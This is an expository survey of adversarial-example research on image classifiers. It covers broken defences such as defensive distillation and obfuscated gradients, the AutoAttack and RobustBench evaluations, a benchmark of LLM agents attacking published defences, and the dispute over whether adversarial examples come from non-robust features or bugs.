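Z(x′) is the list of scores before the softmax. The function f measures how far the target class trails the best other class, so it is positive until the attack succeeds. Once the target leads by κ, f stops falling, and the attack can improve only by shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 0 the attack stops at the decision boundary, while a larger κ requires a more confident mistake.

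To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value. A binary search finds a small c that still produces an adversarial example, because too large a c puts too much weight on changing the label and too little on keeping the perturbation small.

The difference between this margin loss and cross-entropy shows in their gradients. The gradient of cross-entropy for the correct class y is

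−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ∇zᵢ

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so each term nearly vanishes. The gradient of the margin is ∇Zᵢ − ∇Zₜ, where i is the strongest rival of the target. It contains no probabilities, so confidence alone cannot flatten it. (A targeted attack with cross-entropy would also have kept a useful gradient in exact arithmetic, because the logarithm cancels the smallness of the target's probability. Distillation was partly protected by rounding error.)

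Saturation hampers attacks even when nothing rounds to zero. Along the line from an image to its adversarial version, the target class's score rises almost linearly, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. For one loss affected by this, Carlini and Wagner measured a gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. A value of c large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large later.

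Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on 1,000 MNIST attacks. With random target classes, attacks using the margin between the classifier's raw scores always succeeded, while those using the margin between its probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Attacks using cross-entropy also always succeeded, but their perturbations were about 25% larger.

The new attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks, in its ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions. The distillation temperature had essentially no correlation with the size of the perturbation the attack needed. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, where the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation for a random target rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 the average ℓ2 size rose from 0.33 to 0.60, and the average ℓ∞ size from 0.013 to 0.023. That is a real gain, but an ℓ∞ size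 of 0.023 is about 6 grey levels, still within the usual budget of 8.

Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on a standard MNIST network and tried them on a distilled one. Examples that were only just across the decision boundary often failed to transfer, but all of them transferred when κ, the margin by which the wrong class's logit had to exceed the others, was set to 40. Between two standard networks, κ = 20 was enough. They recommend testing defences this way in general, because a defence that hides its gradients may still make the same mistakes as an undefended network.

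### Obfuscated gradients at ICLR 2018

Designers of later defences did test them with many-step attacks, and several reported high robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. It takes three forms:

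- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that calculus cannot handle, such as rounding, or because the computation is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence alters the image or the network at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs many rounds of computation before it classifies the image, so that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on its way back.

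Thermometer encoding is an example of shattering. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 in a ten-level code. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The code changes only when a pixel value crosses into another level, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and his co-authors used the real defence in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of the encoding in the backward pass, where the gradient is computed. This gradient is slightly wrong, but averaged over many steps it leads to an adversarial example.

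Against random defences, attackers average the gradient over many random draws at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation. One ICLR defence randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. Another defence switches off units at random, and its designers had tested it with only a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a numerical instability broke it.

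When a defence adds a long chain of computation, the attacker can search over a different variable, chosen so that the defence's extra rounds leave the image unchanged. The attacker then doesn't need to send a gradient through those rounds.

The table gives accuracy under attack for defences where both the designers' figure and the new one are available.

| Defence | Dataset | Designers' figure | After the new attack |
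|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding an image from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The new attacks completely broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the other, Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. The attack on Defense-GAN succeeded on 45% of the images.

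The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The attacks reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 47% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, which was consistent with the published claims. The results for the second defence, cascade adversarial training, also matched its published claims, but these were much weaker, at about 16% accuracy for half that budget.

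Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%. The attack used in training could not handle the encoding properly, so training left out the perturbations that the network most needed to resist.

### Warning signs and adaptive attacks

The same paper lists five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step one, which suggests that the many-step attack is getting stuck.
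- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

Thermometer encoding had shown one of these signs in its designers' own results. Examples transferred from an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. The claim that Mądry's MNIST network was robust to ℓ2 perturbations failed in the same way, when an attack that used only the network's predicted labels did far better than one that used its gradients.

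These signs can reveal a flawed evaluation, but their absence does not prove that the evaluation is sound. Researchers still began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not obfuscate its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the signs do not cover every case, focusing on defences that inject random noise into the network. The paper that introduced the signs had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

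A better safeguard is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs once the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works. If the designer then changes the defence, the tester has to adapt the attack again.

Adaptive attacks test a defence reliably only if they are thorough. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in a single study, although the designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, repeat that study's lesson that breaking a defence no longer takes new research ideas and mostly requires applying known techniques carefully until one works or all have failed. The problem therefore lies with the people who run the evaluations, who have little incentive to break their own defences.

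### AutoAttack

Since designers tune their own attacks, one response was to take the tuning out of their hands. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame many overestimates on two features of ordinary PGD, its fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. They also found that many papers relied on PGD or weaker versions of it alone. Their AutoAttack suite runs four attacks with settings that stay the same for every model and dataset:

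- APGD-CE is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within a budget.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the scores and uses up to 5,000 queries.

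APGD begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on, at shrinking intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. This lets the attack search widely at first and then refine its best result, without anyone having to choose a step size for each defence.

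The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with a weakness that the Carlini–Wagner margin still has, namely that it grows and shrinks with the scores. With z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) for the scores from highest to lowest, the untargeted form is

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

If the scores are 10, 7 and 4 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all scores by 100, as distillation roughly does, changes the margin from 3 to 300 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 81.3% on clean images and 79.7% under APGD-CE, but only 41.2% under targeted APGD-DLR. In a separate test with PGD, dividing the network's scores by a constant restored the gradient and sharply lowered the measured accuracy.

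AutoAttack combines its four attacks mainly because they fail on different defences, and it counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.5% under APGD-CE, 35.8% under Square Attack and 0% under targeted APGD-DLR. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%, lower than any of the gradient attacks did.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13. For the remaining model, whose designers had run PGD with 180 restarts, the suite's figure was 0.03 points higher. Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences with a version of the suite that averages gradients. It gave a lower figure than the published one for all nine results, by more than 10 points for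 seven.

The drops were large enough to change which methods looked best. The table shows CIFAR-10 models under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except for the last row, which shows an MNIST model under a budget of 0.3.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues, adversarial training with extra data | 89.7% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
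| Zhang and Xu | 90.3% | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues (MNIST) | 98.9% | 64.3% | 0.0% |

According to the published figures, two of these models were more robust than the one trained with extra data. Under AutoAttack, both scored lower than Mądry's network, which lost only three points. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, describe it as a minimum test for a new defence, not the strongest possible attack.

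### What RobustBench admits

Croce and colleagues' public leaderboard, RobustBench, is built around AutoAttack. A fixed suite of attacks is reliable only for models that those attacks can handle, so the leaderboard restricts entry. A model must have gradients with respect to the image that are generally non-zero, give the same output whenever it receives the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. These rules closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradient. They also exclude some legitimate defences, such as those that need randomness, but admitting them would mix reliable figures with unreliable ones.

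The leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy, comparing only those tested on the same dataset and under the same threat model. It covered more than 120 defence models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each model, it lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its robust accuracy, so a stronger attack from outside the suite can correct an entry. The same paper describes a method in which a program chooses the attacks for an ensemble, which Croce and Hein had done by hand.

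### The multi-resolution ensemble

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that their defence, without adversarial training, came close to the best previous robustness results on CIFAR-10 and exceeded them on CIFAR-100. They argue that people recognise an object from a stream of slightly different views, because their eyes constantly make small movements, while a classifier sees one still image.

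Their network therefore receives four copies of each image, at 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels, all scaled back to the same size. Each copy gets random noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack changes the last layer's response from dog to car, most earlier layers still respond as they would to a dog. So they train a simple classifier on each layer and combine the predictions.

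The CrossMax rule combines the layers' predictions to keep one badly fooled layer from outweighing the rest, as it would under averaging. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. For each class it then takes the third-highest value, or the median when the predictors are equally good.

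Suppose three predictors give a cat and a dog scores of (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 30). The average favours the dog by 10 to 1. After the subtractions, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−30, 0). The median is then 0 for the cat and −1 for the dog, so the cat wins.

The best version combined three such networks. Against the form of AutoAttack meant for random defences, it reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. With light adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, compared with 73.7% and 42.7% for the leading RobustBench models. The lead on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance, because those figures come from only 128 test images and are uncertain by seven or eight points either way. The larger lead on CIFAR-100, measured on 512 images, is unlikely to be due to chance.

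Fort and Lakshminarayanan also made an argument they call the interpretability-robustness hypothesis. Attacks on their network produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, as attacks on adversarially trained networks often do. This suggested that the gradients were meaningful and the attack was working.

Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients were still masked. Their plots of the loss around an image were full of spikes, mostly because of the random changes to the input. They also ran a test that involves retraining the last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should always find one, but the attack from the original evaluation did so in only 60% of cases.

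They then trained the defence with its designers' code and built up an attack in stages. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, made on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
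| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The attack used only existing techniques. The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while making the adversarial examples. These examples also fooled the full defence, so CrossMax had mainly been hiding the gradient.

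The first version of this re-evaluation contained a serious error. Its multi-stage attack measured each stage's limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the changes added up. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the perturbations could reach 160/255, twenty times the budget. He maintained that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" under attacks that respect the limit, and that these attacks often produce changes that make sense to people.

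Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, thanked Fort for finding it, and merged their report with one from a second group that had tested the defence independently. To avoid repeating the error, they now save the finished adversarial images and check them with a separate program whose only other inputs are the original images and the defence. The table shows the corrected figures.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to describe an accuracy of 11%, which is higher than an undefended network's but only a quarter of the 44% that Mądry's 2017 network keeps under AutoAttack. The re-evaluation covers only one network, which had no adversarial training. The larger models behind the 72% and 78% claims were not public, so the corrected attack could not be tested on them directly, though they depend on the same CrossMax step.

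The case is also a reason not to treat interpretable gradients as evidence of robustness. Many robust networks have them, but this network had them too, as did ME-Net, an earlier defence that Tramèr's group had already shown to have low robustness.

### Is the standard suite still enough?

AutoAttack still looks like a nearly sufficient test for ordinary adversarially trained networks, since an additional attack barely changed the result for the early RobustBench leader. Against the multi-resolution defence, however, AutoAttack succeeded on about 52% of CIFAR-100 images, while the adaptive attack succeeded on more than 85%. That defence uses randomness and would not meet the RobustBench entry rules, but the gap shows that a defence with a new mechanism needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

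Such attacks take expert time, which is scarce. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective, while their search found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence. They built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test whether agents based on large language models could carry out the attacks. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and must produce adversarial images. A program can check the result by measuring the defence's accuracy on those images.

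While assembling the benchmark, the team found that independent testing is hard even for people. They selected 211 diverse defences with public code from the 1,652 papers, but after a few hours of work on each, they could run the defences from only 46 papers. Outdated software libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. The final set has 51 implementations of real defences, plus 24 that Google had rewritten in clean, simple code for a self-study course.

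An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them, or about eleven, and 54% of the exercises. The exercises implement defences from the same literature, so much of the difference probably comes from the state of the research code. Giving an agent the published attack on a defence did not noticeably help, which also suggests that the agents were not just repeating attacks from their training.

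Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack on their copy of a defence does not prove that the original is broken, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. The scores also cover only models available by March 2025. Agents have become much better at working with unfamiliar code since then, so they would probably score above 21% in late 2026.

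## Why adversarial examples exist: the dispute over non-robust features, 2018–2026

From 2013 to 2016, researchers attributed adversarial examples to the classifier, whether to pockets in its input space, near-linear behaviour, or a decision boundary tilted by overfitting. From 2018, a group at MIT that included Mądry argued that much of the cause lies in the data. On this account, ordinary images contain faint patterns that predict the label, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them. An attacker who reverses these patterns changes the network's answer without any change a person would notice.

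### A problem in which accuracy costs robustness

The argument started from the clean accuracy that networks lose in adversarial training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, asked whether a better method could avoid the loss, and constructed a simple classification problem in which none can. Each input has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

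- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

Suppose the strong feature matches the label y 95% of the time (p = 0.95) and there are 10,000 weak features (d = 10,000), each with mean 0.03y (η = 0.03) and standard deviation 1. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature by that amount against the label, which moves the mean of the average to −0.03y and reduces its accuracy to 0.1%. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that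 feature stays 95% accurate.

Small changes add up here, as they do in the linear explanation. The difference is that the weak features help predict the label, so a classifier that ignores them is less accurate.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this applies to every classifier, linear or not. If a classifier's accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p) against an attacker with a budget of 2η or more. With 99% accuracy, the limit is 19%. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so a classifier that errs on 1% of all inputs must predict the class indicated by the weak features in at least four fifths of those cases. The attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and reverses the weak ones, which makes it look exactly like an input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier again predicts the class indicated by the weak features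 at least four fifths of the time, so it gets at most a fifth of these inputs right, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. On the remaining 5% of inputs, every feature now points to the wrong class.

More data would not help, because even a classifier that knows the full distribution is most accurate when it uses the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, if the weak features are slightly stronger, ordinary training on this problem gives a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes both accuracies equal to p.

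The theorem shows only that such a conflict can exist, not that photographs contain one, because Tsipras and colleagues built the problem so that no classifier could be both robust and very accurate. Their results on real images suggest that the conflict occurs there too. On MNIST, a standard linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding the other pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets.

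Networks trained in the ordinary way show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones took smaller perturbations to fool. The curve it fits to the ℓ∞ results implies that fooling a model with 80% accuracy takes a perturbation about a third as large as fooling one with 60%. The paper suggests that a model that learns to tell dog breeds apart has to be more sensitive to small differences, and that this sensitivity also helps the attacker. However, the models also differed in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy.

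### Useful features and robust features

In 2019 much the same group turned the strong and weak features into a general theory. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a single number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes labelled 1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful if its average agreement with the label is at least ρ:

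E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is γ-robustly useful if agreement of at least γ remains after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

E[ min over δ ∈ Δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. In the example above, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under attack. The rescaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, which falls to −0.95. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so the strong feature's robustness gives it no advantage.

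Ilyas and colleagues use a second example to show where such features might come from, in which the inputs of two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means. Suppose that brightness averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a faint pattern averages 0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives brightness a weight of 1 and the faint pattern a weight of 125. This classifier is 99.6% accurate, compared with 84% for brightness alone, but a change of 0.06 in the faint pattern reverses its prediction on a typical input. That change is large relative to the pattern's standard deviation but tiny in the ℓ2 norm used to measure the attacker's changes. They prove that robust training acts as if the data varied more in every direction, so the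 classifier relies less on the faint pattern.

Tanay and Griffin had also attributed adversarial examples to directions in which images hardly vary, but they thought classifiers relied on those directions because of overfitting. In the non-robust features account, the faint pattern in those directions is real and would also help classify new images.

The theory does not require accuracy and robustness to be incompatible. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one instead.

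### Images rebuilt from a robust network

To test the theory on real images, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody has a list of these features, so they used an adversarially trained network as a filter, on the assumption that whatever it responds to is robust. For each training image x with label y, they proceeded as follows:

1. Record the values in the robust network's last hidden layer when its input is x.
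2. Pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Change that image by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, until it produces nearly the same values in that layer.
4. Add the result to the new training set with the label y.

Because the starting image is random, any feature the robust network does not use should be unrelated to the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter. The attacks in the table are ℓ2 attacks.

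| Training images | Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the standard network | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt images, without any adversarial examples, produced a substantially robust network. The control rules out the rebuilding itself as the cause. Up to 2,500 steps of PGD and an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss lowered the 48% figure by no more than two percentage points. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the filter.

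The experiment refutes the idea that ordinary training produces fragile networks regardless of the data. It is less clear that the rebuilt images contain only robust features, since the new network is far less robust than the one used as the filter. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting and differences between rebuilt and real images.

### Learning from apparently mislabelled images

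In the more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to do the opposite and leave non-robust features as the only useful ones. They took a standard network and attacked every training image with 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, until the network assigned it to a target class t, then relabelled the image as t. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. In one version the target class is random, and in the other it is always the next class in the list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every dog "frog".

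The accuracies below are for a new network trained on these images and tested on unaltered images with their correct labels. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

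Guessing would be right 10% or 11% of the time. If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the attacked network, a new network that learned to recognise them would do no better than guessing on unaltered photographs. Since the new network does recognise real frogs, the perturbations that made the attacked network answer "frog" must contain something that real frog photographs also contain.

The version with fixed targets is the stricter test. Every image that looks like a dog is labelled "frog", so the visible content also predicts the label. But a network that learned this rule would classify real dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network's accuracy of 43.7% means that it often relied on the faint pattern even though an obvious one was available.

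This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which the explanations based on pockets and tilted boundaries did not. If the patterns belong to the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them will fool all of these networks. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-target set made with one ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from that set, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled standard networks of the same architecture. A correlation across only five architectures is weak evidence, however.

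### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of responses, several of which reran the experiments. The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who looked for adversarial examples that contain no learnable feature. His attack uses the network f and ten more networks fᵢ that differ only in their random starting weights. With L for the loss, y for the true class and t for the target, it minimises

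L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks predicting the right one. The attack should therefore avoid any pattern that all the networks have learned. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these examples on CIFAR-10. In the last column, a network counts as right if it predicts the class that follows the image's true class in the list, as it would if it had learned from the visible content of its training images.

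| Attack | Examples that fool a new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 up to 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 up to 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the original network at least 98% of the time but hardly ever fooled a new one. A network trained on them learned only to match what the images visibly showed to the wrong labels. He concludes that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on the method used to find them.

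Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier withstands ℓ∞ perturbations up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet on 10,000 of these images, and it was still robust after one pass through the training data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. In this case the weakness comes from overfitting to wrong labels, which is closer to Tanay and Griffin's explanation.

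Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They argue that fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer between models and that a classifier trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images, which is what their account of transfer predicts.

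The reply is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the original paper's title makes. Engstrom and colleagues also say that networks trained on the fixed-target set learn the non-robust rule better than the visible one. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version, which used ordinary PGD, the order is reversed, with 40.4% for the visible rule and 23.7% for the non-robust one. Useful non-robust features evidently exist, but how well a network learns them relative to visible features depends on the details of the attack.

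### Leaks, mixtures and other ways of learning

A small perturbation can also strengthen a robust feature slightly. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1, which is too little to reverse it. If the labels are random, the feature starts out uncorrelated with them, but moving it by 0.1 towards each new label creates a weak correlation that a network could learn. The random-target result might therefore come partly from robust features.

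In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this leakage using ten provably robust features taken from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained on the random-target set with only these features was 23.5% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. After allowing for the 10% expected from guessing, leakage explains at least a quarter of the random-target result, and stronger robust features might explain more. The same model trained on the fixed-target set reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so Goh considers that result sounder. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed-target set for this reason.

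The definition of a non-robust feature is loose enough to include features whose fragile part doesn't help predict the label. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh calculates that a linear feature's usefulness under attack equals its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty. For ℓ2 attacks of size up to ε, the penalty is ε times the length of the feature's weight vector, divided by the feature's standard deviation before scaling. When Goh plotted the main directions of variation in photographs of trucks and frogs, none was both useful and non-robust. He could construct such a feature by adding up many weak ones, as Tsipras and colleagues had done, or by mixing a robust, useful feature with fragile noise that predicts nothing.

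Ilyas and colleagues accept this criticism of their definition but answer it with the fixed-target experiment. If a non-robust feature were only a visible feature mixed with noise, an attack would reverse only the noise. A network trained on the attacked images would then learn the misleading visible rule and fail on the test set. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. The theory therefore depends more on the experiments than on its formal statement.

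In 2023, Li, Wang and colleagues challenged the description of non-robust features as "useful". They reported that these features predict labels well in ordinary supervised training but work poorly for other learning methods, including some that learn from unlabelled images. This does not contradict the relabelling experiments, which used supervised training throughout, but it suggests that the features are shortcuts for one kind of task rather than general properties of the objects in the pictures.

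### Separating the two kinds in 2026

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, propose a way to tell whether an attack has altered a feature or exploited a bug, based on how well it transfers to other networks. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average the copies' predicted probabilities. They then measure how far this average moves between the original image and its adversarial version, and divide by the usual distance between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had really changed class, so the perturbation has altered a feature they share. A score near 0 means only the attacked network has changed its answer, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

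To check the measure, they first repeated the relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10. A new network trained on ordinary PGD examples reached 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, but one trained on examples made with Nakkiran's method reached only 11.3% and 7.8%. They then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the finished adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while 86% of the examples made with Nakkiran's method went back to the right one.

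The table gives the share of successful PGD examples with a score below 0.10 for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights, rather than the pixels, change slightly.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
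| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

Most of the weakest attack's successes against the standard network were bugs, while at the usual budget of 8/255 nearly all of them altered shared features. Adversarial training made both kinds harder to produce. Sharpness-aware training removed many bugs and raised accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%, but it left the features as fragile as before. Altering them took an average ℓ∞ perturbation of about 3 grey levels after either standard or sharpness-aware training, and 13 after adversarial training. The two weaknesses therefore respond differently to training, which is good evidence that they are distinct.

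The percentages describe what PGD finds, though, not how many bugs exist. A bug within 1/255 of an image is also within 8/255 of it, but an attack with the larger budget follows a stronger signal and alters features instead. The measure also counts any pattern as a bug if only one copy happened to learn it, even when the pattern predicts the label. Crawford and colleagues think bugs and features probably lie on a spectrum.

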